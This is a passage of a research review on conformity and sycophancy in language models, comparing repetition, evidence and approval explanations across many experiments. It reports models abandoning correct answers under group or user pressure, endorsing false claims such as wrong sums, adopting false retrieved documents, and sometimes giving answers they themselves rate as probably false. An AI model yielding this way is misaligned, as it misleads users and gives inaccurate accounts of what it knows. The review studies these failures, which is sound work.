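A language model might give the group's answer simply because that answer is in the prompt. Text often repeats itself, so a model trained to predict text learns that a word which has just appeared several times is likely to appear again. If six participants have chosen B, then B becomes a more probable next letter, even if the model hasn't weighed their answers as evidence and its training never rewarded agreement. If the model was already close to choosing B, a small increase in that probability is enough to change its answer. This explanation therefore also predicts that models yield more often when they are uncertain.

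Repetition also seems to change what people believe. People judge repeated statements to be truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the first demonstration, from 1977, in which college students rated 60 statements over three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements came up repeatedly and others only once. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The simplest version of the explanation for models requires only that repetition makes a model more likely to produce an answer, not that it changes what the model believes.

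### The repeated letter in Zhu and colleagues' prompts

As a model generates each piece of text, it assigns weights, called attention, that control how much each earlier piece contributes to the calculation. Zhu and colleagues mapped these weights for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 on an MMLU question about neural networks, where the participants had all chosen B and the model also chose B. The weights were concentrated on the repeated choices rather than on the number of participants, and they concluded that this misplaced attention led to conformity.

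One question is very little evidence, and the attention pattern would look much the same if the model were treating the participants' answers as evidence. It would still have to read those answers, and it could ignore the stated number of participants because the prompt lists them all. Attention weights also show which text a model draws on, but not whether that text makes an answer more or less likely. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

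Zhu and colleagues removed the repetition by replacing the list of answers with a single statement from an organiser that all the participants before the model had chosen B. The model then answered the neural network question correctly, and conformity fell substantially across MMLU, though the team charted the reductions without stating figures. A model that only weighed evidence should have conformed about as much as before, since the majority was the same. This result supports the repetition account better than the attention map does. However, the shortened prompt also replaced the participants' own words with someone else's report of them, which could have made their answers less persuasive.

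In another version, Zhu and colleagues kept the list and added one participant who gave a different wrong answer. This clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but had less effect in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with. The team gave exact figures only for a related test in which a user suggested wrong answers to trivia questions. When the user named two wrong answers instead of one, Llama 3's rate of agreement with the user fell from 63.2% to 41.4% in the base version and from 25.2% to 12.4% in the instruction-tuned version. By the procedure they describe, they added the second answer only where the first had already misled the model. The rate therefore could not rise, and the test would have missed any questions on which two wrong answers misled the model but one did not.

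The repetition account doesn't easily explain the effect of the added dissenter, because B still appears just as often. A simple evidence account doesn't easily explain it either. If the participants answer independently and choose evenly among the wrong options when they err, a vote for C is equally likely whether A or B is correct, so it shouldn't help A against B. Each account needs a further assumption, perhaps that the dissenter breaks a pattern the model would otherwise continue, or that the dissent shows these participants make mistakes.

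Models conformed more when participants used a natural phrase such as "My answer is Kings" than when they gave only the answer, and confident phrasing increased conformity further. Hesitant phrasing lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, as we would expect if they treated hesitant answers as weaker evidence, but it raised conformity in Mistral and Qwen2.

### The same answer with no speaker

If repeated text causes the yielding, models should still yield when the text is attributed to no one. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, using six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, then saw six inserted lines and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation. In the key condition, each line read "The answer is" followed by the wrong option that the model had found most likely.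 A note introduced the lines only as text that had appeared before the final answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| What the researchers inserted | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, worded differently each time | 65.9% |
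| The wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |
| The wrong answer in a corrupted log | 67.7% |

Overall, models yielded less with numbered people than with no speaker, although Gemma and Llama yielded slightly more. Five sixths of the 79.4% yielding seen with the expert panel remained when there was no speaker, so a study that tested only the panel might have attributed all of it to social influence. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models yield mainly to please the participants.

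The link with uncertainty also remains without a speaker. The models abandoned 77.3% of the correct answers to which they had given a probability below 0.9, compared with 66.5% of correct answers overall. But confidence protected them much less than it would if a small rise were enough to change the outcome. Even when a model gave its answer a probability above 0.99, it switched in 52% to 70% of cases. The wrong option must have trailed by at least 4.6 in log-odds on those questions, so a small rise would not have been enough. Initial confidence was also a poor predictor of which answers would change. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged answer, the changed answer had the lower initial confidence only about 62% of the time.

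Removing the speaker still leaves evidence, since a line stating that the answer is B, placed just before the model must answer, looks a lot like an answer key. Hu and Qu favor an informational reading, in which the model treats the inserted text as evidence and the source determines how much it counts. In a smaller test with two of the models, they kept six identical lines and varied only a short phrase about where the text came from. The models abandoned 98.7% of their correct answers when the phrase mentioned an expert and 52.0% when it described the text as an unrelated random string. Repetition can't explain that difference, because only the phrase changed. The 52.0% figure better indicates the effect of repetition alone, since a random string gives no reason to change an answer.

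Repeating an unattributed line also failed to increase yielding. With the same two models, one such line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. Yielding did rise with more named speakers, from 51.3% with one to 62.7% with six. Hu and Qu suggest that one line is a concise cue, whereas many identical lines start to look like a disturbance in the text. If so, the answer's presence and apparent credibility matter more than how often it appears.

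The result for the nonexistent option, E, shows that answer-like lines don't generally disrupt a model's answers. But Hu and Qu measured only the probabilities of the options that existed, so they would have missed even a strong tendency to copy E.

### A stated answer and a bare objection

Tran's figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how much of the model's yielding depends on the user naming an answer and how much on the user objecting to one. The model first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and the user then sent one of several follow-ups.

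| User's message | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the answer the user names changes the model's answer and that the user's stance does not. This is right about corrections but less convincing for the correct answers that the model abandoned. A bare objection, which gave the model no answer to repeat, overturned almost as many of these as a wrong suggestion did. Tran compares the effect to added randomness, since the objection gives the model no direction, but the explanation still has to include a reaction to disagreement.

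The model was less likely to abandon a correct answer when a message that gave a wrong answer also objected to the model's. This doesn't fit repetition, which predicts no difference, or the approval account, which predicts that open disagreement adds pressure. The model may treat an objection as a sign of dispute and a plain statement as information, but the two messages also differed in wording.

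Literal copying can't explain the corrections either. When the user gave the correct answer under a different name, the model corrected 77% of persistent errors, but fewer than half of those corrections used exactly that name. In the others, the model connected the name with the answer and worded it differently.

Tran also compared four measures of the model's confidence before and after the user's message: its stated confidence, the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer, the output of a classifier trained on its internal activity to recognise correct first answers, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The table gives the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

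| User's message | Stated confidence | Probability of wording | Internal classifier | Self-rated truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The first row is some of the clearest evidence for an effect of repetition. Asking again gives the model no new evidence, but its wording became more probable once its earlier answer was in the conversation, while its rating of whether the answer was true barely changed. In four other models, self-rated truth also stayed within 0.03, and the probability of the wording rose in all but Mistral. A model can become more likely to produce an answer without rating it as more likely to be true.

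Something similar happened when the model gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one. Its rating of how likely its answer was to be true fell by 0.845 on average, to at most about 0.16, so it was giving an answer that it rated as probably false. If the user's suggestion had convinced it, the rating should have stayed high. This is a problem for the informational account, but it doesn't favor repetition over approval, since some of Asch's students also gave answers they thought were wrong. There were only 30 such cases, all from one small model, and if the model made the rating without regard to the user's message, the rating might only reflect what the model would have said alone.

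Hu and Qu found that models gave their new, wrong answers an average probability of 0.92. This figure measures how likely the model was to produce the option, and under the repetition account, the inserted text would raise that likelihood. A high probability therefore need not mean that the model had become convinced.

The choice of signal can also hide the link between uncertainty and yielding. Before the follow-up, Qwen's stated confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for each of the other three signals.

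### Wrong documents and prior confidence

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, so researchers have studied what happens when a document contradicts the answer a model would otherwise give. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early study, tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The researchers gave the models relevant documents in which they had altered the answer by amounts ranging from small to absurd. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%.

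For the models whose probabilities they could read, the researchers compared how often the models adopted the document's answer with the probability of their original answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. Zhu and colleagues found a similar relationship between confidence and conformity, but here there was no group to join and nobody to please, so the relationship is not specific to social influence. The result also doesn't show that repetition causes the yielding, because a relevant document is evidence, and the standard prompt told the models to use it.

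Models were less likely to adopt absurd values. In one example, GPT-4o accepted a document giving 45 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug, but kept its own answer of 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. The document's figure was equally prominent in both prompts. The model may be judging plausibility, but the repetition account can also explain the difference if 300 mg started out so improbable that the same boost couldn't make it the most likely answer.

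In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The study used views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for confidence. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, first for the most obscure third of subjects and then for the most famous third.

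| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to rely on its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

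When the false sentence came before the question, fame made almost no difference except in Llama. The sentence may have overturned nearly every answer, so that no difference could show. The link between fame and yielding was clear in most of the models once they had committed to an answer, and it returned when the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge. However, each figure for that prompt comes from only 33 or 34 questions.

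Fame is an imperfect measure of confidence. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly by themselves, and some of the false answers about famous subjects were more obviously absurd, such as one naming a director of *Breaking Bad* who had died decades before the series began. Measuring each model's probability for each answer, as Wu and colleagues did, would be better.

A model's own answer might protect it from yielding by adding a competing answer to the prompt, which would fit the repetition account. But the position of that answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 adopted 98.2% of the false answers when the user reminded it of its earlier answer, and 84.0% when that answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn. The second prompt also warned that a new source disagreed, so position may not explain the whole difference, but the number of times each answer appears can't fully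 explain the yielding.

The instructions had the largest effect. All five models adopted essentially every false answer when told to use only the document. When shown the same sentence but told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 adopted 6.1% and Claude 7.6%. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that the effect of a conflicting document depends on which source the task requires, and that models rely more on their own knowledge when the document is implausible. Some apparent conformity could therefore come from how a model interprets the task. A prompt that lists other people's answers and then asks for one more does not specify whether the model should judge independently.

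### What a repetition account has to add

The most obvious objection to this view is that models respond to who gives an answer. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, experts had more influence than friends, even though both groups gave the same answers equally often. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) treats public settings as ones that strengthen the wish for acceptance. If models yielded more when the group could see their replies, the view would have even more trouble explaining it, because hiding the replies leaves the repeated text unchanged.

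*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on invented facts, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge, and found that they preferred information from more credible sources. Repeating information from a less preferred source could reverse that preference, and instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent this. Further training made the models ignore repetition while keeping their preferences among sources, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separable.

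Repetition can explain the effect of expertise only if the surrounding words change how much a repeated answer counts. This is plausible, because in written text people accept an expert's claim more often than a stranger's, and a model that predicts text well should learn that pattern. But a model that gives more weight to answers from sources that are usually right is doing much of what the informational account describes.

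The two accounts still predict different behaviour when familiar words don't match a source's actual reliability. A model that has learned only which phrases tend to precede agreement should respond to the word "expert" but largely ignore an unusual statement that a source is right 5% of the time. The small models in Guo and colleagues' experiments behaved roughly this way, moving towards the option named by a predictor that was never right. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B instead responded too strongly to stated accuracy. Repetition and learned associations may therefore explain more of the yielding in the smallest models, though the two studies also used different tasks.

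This view would need an addition to explain the effects of being observed. Training text contains many descriptions of people giving in to a group, including accounts of Asch's experiment, and a model could reproduce that behavior when a prompt resembles them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that naming the Asch experiment in the prompt greatly changed how often OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed, but made no difference to two Llama models. In some responses, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length of the line and then said it was following the group's consensus.

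Naming an experiment doesn't repeat the group's answer, and a model that states the correct length hasn't lost track of it among the repetitions. Imitation would explain both results without any wish for approval. But a model that imitates approval-seeking people should also conform more when others are watching, so changing only who sees the answer can't distinguish imitation from a tendency that training rewarded.

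## Whether models still conform on questions they plainly know

If training for approval has left models with a tendency to agree however certain they are, they should sometimes give up answers they plainly know. Exam questions test this poorly, because a model can give the same answer 100 times and still have little basis for it. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, models switched on roughly 5% to 49% of zero-entropy questions, those they had answered the same way every time, but they may not have known those answers. Easier questions are a better test, and on these the newest models hardly yield at all. Some older or smaller models, however, gave way almost completely on tasks they did nearly perfectly alone.

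### One sentence asked hundreds of times

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They argue that Asch's experiment worked partly because people find it easy to compare lines. They wanted a task that is as easy for a language model, so they chose filling in a missing word. One of their ten sentences describes a soup that looks plain but turns out to be surprisingly ____.

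Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, in a new chat each time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou kept the words that the model wrote at least five times. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, suggest words that the tested model had never written for that sentence. The suggested words were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word, moderately distant from it, or far from it.

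Each multiple-choice question then listed two of these words and two filler words with distant meanings, in random order. The model answered 100 times alone, and then 100 times with each of four groups of 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants. The participants all gave whichever of the two main words the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is the share of trials in which the model chose that word with the group, minus the share in which it chose the word alone. If a model picks "anxiety" in 10% of trials alone and in 60% with a group, the shift is 50 percentage points.

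| Pair of words in the question | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant increase at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent word and another that the model wrote | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Most frequent word and a near word | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Most frequent word and a medium word | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Most frequent word and a far word | 0 points | 0 of 60 |
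| Near word and medium word | 43 points | 47 of 60 |

All six models conformed. When the group chose between two of the model's own words, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average shift of 22 points on these questions. Increasing the group from five to ten participants changed the averages by less than 3 points.

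In GPT-6 Sol, the larger group often had less influence. For a sentence about a surgeon in a chaotic emergency room, five participants moved the model from "composed" to "collected" in 60% of trials, while ten did so in only 10%. A reader who suspected that ten identical answers were not independent would also discount them, but nobody has tested whether this explains the drop.

### Why the labels are open to doubt

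Rajasekaran and Vasileiou relate their results to Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence. They call the influence informational when the group moves the model towards a word it also writes on its own, since the group may have settled a choice between answers the model already found plausible. They consider the influence closer to normative when the group moves the model towards a word it never wrote on its own. They use these terms to label the settings and don't claim that a model experiences social pressure.

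The shifts of 30 and 24 points don't show the yielding that the approval account needs, because the near words are not wrong answers. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Terra defined a near word as one that means the same as the original in that sentence. In another sentence, a student named Anna sees trigonometry problems on her exam. GPT-6 Sol chose "dread" over "anxiety" as her feeling in all 100 trials when it answered alone, but chose "anxiety" in 96 of 100 when five participants had chosen it. Either word fits the sentence, so the model could switch without giving up anything it knew.

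A model may often choose a word from a list even if it never wrote that word in 100 attempts. For a boy's first weeks at a new school, GPT-6 Luna wrote "loneliness" most often and never wrote "homesickness", but when both were on the list, it chose "homesickness" slightly more often. The participants therefore all said "loneliness", and the experiment counted a shift towards the word the model had written most often as a shift in the more normative setting. At least six of the 120 questions with near and medium words have this reversal. These are too few to account for the averages, but they show that a word's absence from 100 samples is weak evidence that the model would not choose it.

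In free answers, GPT-6 Sol sometimes described the view from a summit as "spectacular", but on the multiple-choice question it chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" 100 times out of 100. When two participants disagreed with it, it chose "spectacular" 99 times. The entropy of its initial choices indicated complete certainty, but its free answers show that it treated both words as suitable even without opposition.

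Models seem to shift more readily to words that fit the sentence well. One sentence describes a gallery that has almost no visitors despite free entry. GPT-6 Sol and both Claude models never moved from "empty" to "bare", although "bare" was meant to be a near word. It fits badly because a bare gallery is one that lacks pictures rather than visitors.

The group was clearly wrong only when it chose the far words, which come closest to answers that a model plainly knows to be wrong. Many are opposites, such as "full" for "empty", "disgusting" for "delicious" and "easy" for "complicated", and they clash with the rest of the sentence. Ten participants who unanimously chose such a word had no measurable effect on the six frontier models on average, and none of the 60 questions showed a significant increase.

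This result doesn't rule out a constant push towards agreement. When GPT-6 Sol went from never choosing "anxiety" to choosing it 96% of the time, the log-odds of that word probably rose by at least 6.6. The same push would leave "excitement", the far word for Anna's feeling, below 3% if the model had initially given it a probability below about one in 25,000, which is quite believable for an opposite. But any such push was too weak to overturn a plain answer, and that is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that makes models conform regardless of what they know.

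### Facts, puzzles and personal choices

The participants in that experiment stated their answers only once, and a user who keeps insisting might be more persuasive. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3, on 200 questions. They switched off the models' extended reasoning before answering. After the model's first answer, the user pushed one particular answer in three further messages. In the first, the user claimed to be "actually pretty sure" of it, and in the last, the user asked the model to confirm it plainly. Each conversation had 13 versions, which differed in what came before each push, such as a claim of expertise or a statement of despair.

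Two other language models graded the replies. On 120 replies where they agreed, the majority label from three human annotators matched theirs 118 times. The table shows how often a model's last reply endorsed the answer it was pushed toward, excluding conversations where its first reply had already endorsed that answer.

| Kind of question | What the user might push | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
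| Common and clinical facts | Water boils at 110 °C at standard pressure | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles, shallow | An answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles, deep | An answer that only 4 to 16 clues together rule out | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | A galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | One side of a political dispute | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% |

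The first row covers 50 common facts and 12 clinical ones, such as the number of the US mental health crisis line. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.0% in Grok 4.3 to 3.6% in MiniMax M3. On the clinical facts alone, no model exceeded 5.8%. Some models conceded and later took it back, but including those concessions raises the overall rate only to about 1.8%. Two of the common-fact questions were ambiguous. For example, the nearest star could reasonably be either the Sun or Proxima Centauri.

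Models conformed more often on the puzzles when the user's claim was harder to check. Each puzzle lists clues about who lives in which house and owns what, and comes with two questions. The user's wrong answer to the shallow question contradicts a single clue. To reject the wrong answer to the deep question, the model has to combine several clues, and Yang and colleagues used a solver to compute the smallest number needed. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 clues were needed. The length of the puzzle can't explain the difference, because both questions come with the same clues.

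### Flipping and deferring

A model that adopts a wrong answer to a puzzle may have known the right one, or may never have been able to solve it. Yang and colleagues call the first case a flip and the second deference. To tell them apart, they looked at how the model had answered the same puzzle, before any pressure, in the other 12 versions of the conversation. They counted the puzzle as solvable for that model if at least 80% of these answers were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were. Because they left out the conversation they were classifying, a lucky first answer there could not make the puzzle look solvable.

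On deep puzzles, models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Claude Sonnet 5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations but deferred in 13 of 24. Yang and colleagues conclude that on hard problems, models fail mainly by following a confident user when they have no verified answer of their own.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of knowing the answer, because the user's claim tends to be easier to refute in puzzles the model can solve. A fairer comparison would match solvable and unsolvable puzzles on the number of clues. But the 3.5% figure matters most for the approval account, and it doesn't depend on a comparison. It may even overstate how often models yield when they know the answer, since a model could miss a "solvable" puzzle up to a fifth of the time.

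Solving a system of linear equations with eight unknowns takes a lot of calculation, but checking someone else's solution takes only one substitution. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems without extended reasoning, yet its last reply accepted the user's wrong solution in only 1.2% of conversations. But it had accepted that solution earlier in 27.6% of conversations, so it didn't always check before agreeing.

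Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna went from solving 24.4% of deep puzzles to 98.1%, and Claude from 69.9% to 100%. Neither model accepted a wrong answer in any conversation about puzzles or equations (548 for Claude and 648 for GPT-5.6 Luna). Without reasoning, Claude had accepted wrong answers on deep puzzles 19.2% of the time, but some of the hardest problems dropped out of the comparison because its replies exceeded the length limit. Among conversations observed in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points. More reasoning should not have eliminated a general tendency to please the user, unless it also made the models better at resisting that tendency.

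Yang and colleagues liken deference to informational influence, and the 77.0% endorsement of personal choices to normative influence. The second comparison is weaker. If someone can't decide between a bath and a walk and then says three times that they prefer the bath, that is good evidence that they will enjoy the bath more. Agreeing may please them, but it is also sensible advice. The model also has no known answer to abandon.

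### Agreeing that one plus one is 956,446

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave Google's Flan-PaLM models about 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked whether the models agreed. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest of the four models rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and said they agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too.

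No realistic estimate of a professor's reliability would justify this response, so it is some of the strongest evidence that a model can drop an answer it plainly knows for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The model wasn't necessarily seeking approval, though. The user's message contained the phrase "I agree with the claim", and the model then chose between "Agree" and "Disagree", so it could have repeated the user's word without regard to the sum.

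Wei and colleagues largely removed the behaviour by training the models further on statements unrelated to mathematics, paired with user opinions that varied at random, regardless of whether the statement was true. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The training worked well only when they left out statements that the model could not judge correctly by itself. The researchers suggest that a model can't learn to put the truth ahead of the user's opinion on a statement whose truth it doesn't know.

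Even in 2023, not all models yielded this way. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, and suggested that additional training data or hidden instructions might explain this.

### Asch's lines in pictures and in text

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families a visual task like Asch's. The models had to say which of two options matched a reference image in line length, colour or number of dots. The models performed nearly perfectly alone. The researchers then added up to ten earlier responses, all wrong, and measured the probability that each model gave to the wrong option. In most models this probability kept rising as the group grew, and in some it came close to 100%.

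This is much more conformity than current frontier models showed with far words or plain facts. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the group's responses were right, and almost vanished when half were. Bellina and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is not just an artefact of the prompt. But a model that copies the most frequent letter would behave the same way, since each letter appears equally often when half the responses are right.

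They also varied difficulty as Asch did, by making the two colours more alike. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, conformity rose with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The model's own confidence had no consistent effect across models once difficulty was held fixed, which seems to contradict the other evidence that uncertain models yield more.

The measure of confidence may explain this. Bellina and colleagues used the logit of the correct answer, a score that the model converts into a probability. If they used that score alone, it is a poor guide to confidence, because the probabilities of the two options depend only on the gap between their scores. Difficulty may then have been a better indicator of how narrowly the correct answer's score exceeded the other's.

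A text version gave the opposite result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B with five scripted participants, and found no conformity when the prompt presented the line judgments as a routine task and assigned the model no personality. With 120 trials per model, the true rates could be as high as about 3%. Naming the Asch experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's rate to 83.3% on the line judgments and to 39.2% on a parallel task with strings of invented symbols. Since the model did not conform without the name, the 83.3% is better evidence of how it responds to a description of a famous experiment than of how it responds to a group.

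### What could reconcile the results

Whether a group or a single user applies the pressure doesn't explain the differences. Groups strongly influenced the models that judged images but not those that judged lines in text as a routine task. A single user influenced Flan-PaLM but had almost no effect on models' answers to factual questions in Yang and colleagues' tests. When the user in those tests said that everyone they had asked agreed with the pushed answer, models ended up endorsing it in 17.4% of conversations across all kinds of questions, compared with 15.0% when the user only repeated it.

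Repeated pushing also makes little difference. Of the concessions that lasted to the end of Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. The models pushed three times also yielded less on plain facts than Flan-PaLM did after one message.

How plausible the wrong answer is to the model explains more. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study, models readily switched to words that suited the sentence and ignored words that didn't. But an answer can seem plausible to a person and not to a model. When users in Yang and colleagues' study pushed Lyon as the capital of France, the models kept answering Paris, even though Lyon is a large French city. Conversely, Flan-PaLM accepted incorrect sums that nobody would find plausible.

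Newer models probably resist better on plain facts, but age can't fully explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did not follow the group on the text version of the line task when the prompt presented it as routine, while GPT-4o, from the same year, got only five of ten circle comparisons right under pressure in the BMC Psychiatry trial. A single model can also behave very differently depending on the question. Claude Sonnet 5 ended up endorsing a false fact in 0.5% of conversations in Yang and colleagues' study, but its 78% on exam questions in Shapira and colleagues' tests means it must have accepted more than half of the user's wrong suggestions there.

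Whether models conform on questions they plainly know seems to depend most on what researchers accept as proof that a model knows the answer. Near-perfect accuracy is a weaker standard than it sounds, since six fairly reliable people who agree on a different answer can outweigh even 99% confidence, and Bellina and colleagues used groups of up to ten. A model knows the capital of France in a stronger sense, because it has learned many related facts that would also have to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that models are less likely to abandon answers supported in this way, even among answers they always gave correctly.

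On plain facts, then, current models yield in somewhere between zero and a few percent of cases, and this is all that approval would have to explain there. Defenders of the approval account can reply that developers have trained models to hold on to facts, and that the tendency to seek approval survives where no such training applies. Yang and colleagues' results fit this reply, since models differed widely on contested policy and personal choices. Endorsement of the pushed policy position ranged from 0.4% in Grok 4.3 to 51.4% in DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the reply shifts the approval account from facts to opinions. Even if approval could explain why models go along with a user's opinions, uncertainty or the wording of the prompt would still have to explain most of the correct answers that models abandon on hard questions.

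## Whether cues of approval change the yielding

So far, researchers have mostly argued for the role of approval by estimating how much of the yielding can be explained by uncertainty or evidence, then attributing the rest to a tendency to please. The Vanderbilt team did this with switches at zero entropy, and Zhong and colleagues did it with the extra weight that models gave to advisers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did something similar with words that a model had never written alone. But the remainder also includes the effects of everything the researchers failed to measure, including leftover uncertainty.

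A more direct test changes how much approval is at stake and keeps the evidence the same. The model gets the same question and the same people's answers in two versions, but those people will see its reply in only one of them. Their answers are no more likely to be right in that version, so a model that used them only as evidence should yield equally often in both. If it yields more often when they will see its reply, something other than evidence has influenced it, however certain it was at first. Deutsch and Gerard ran this kind of test when they compared open and anonymous answers.

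Cues that affect only approval are hard to find. Soffer and colleagues cite a study by Abrams and colleagues (1990) in which people followed an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from an opposing one, against a neutral baseline of 32%. A wish to belong could explain this, but people may also consider members of their own group better judges. The professor, friend and dog used as cues by Guo and colleagues likewise differ both in expertise and in how much one might want to please them.

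### A vote between a banana and an apple

Bito and colleagues at the University of Tokyo varied approval more cleanly in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (April 2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The prompt placed the model in a meeting of 20 people who would decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They told the model that it currently preferred one fruit in private, and that everyone it had asked informally preferred the other. The model then replied with only its vote.

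The choice between the two fruits has no right answer. Bito and colleagues chose such a question to measure normative influence, because if there were a right answer, the others' opinions would also be information about it. They ran each condition 120 times and measured the share of votes for the others' fruit. They also swapped the two fruits and averaged the results, so that a general preference for one fruit would not look like conformity.

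| What varied | Higher-stakes or better-informed version | Comparison | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Everyone sees each person's vote | The vote is secret | 4 of 6 |
| Later evaluation | The vote counts in a performance review | It doesn't count | 5 of 6 |
| Continuing relations | The others are regular teammates | They are strangers whom the model won't meet again | 4 of 6 |
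| Knowledge | The others have seen the room and noted its wall color and lighting | They haven't seen it | 5 of 6 |

The tests of evaluation and continuing relations both used a named ballot. Bito and colleagues charted the conformity rates but stated only one in the text, 100% for Llama 3.1 70B under a named ballot. That model therefore could not conform more when relations continued. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in a review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the changes, including the one about knowledge, so we can't tell from its results which kind of influence is stronger.

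The ballot comparison is the best of the four because only one sentence differs, and that sentence gives no information about how good the others' judgment is. The other two approval cues may also give the model other reasons to yield. Regular teammates may have to live with the choice of fruit, which is a reason to accommodate them even if they never learn how the model voted. A performance review implies that somebody will judge the vote by some standard, and the colleagues' opinions may be the model's best clue to that standard. Baron and colleagues found that people also conformed more on a hard task when accuracy mattered more, so greater conformity under evaluation need not mean a stronger wish for acceptance.

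The number of runs makes the results look more reliable than they are. Bito and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini and to 0.1 for the Llama models, and could not set it for GPT-5.1. At such low temperatures, a model mostly repeats the same vote. If a model always votes the same way within each of the two fruit orders, its rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and 120 runs provide little more information than two. Several models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than the number of runs.

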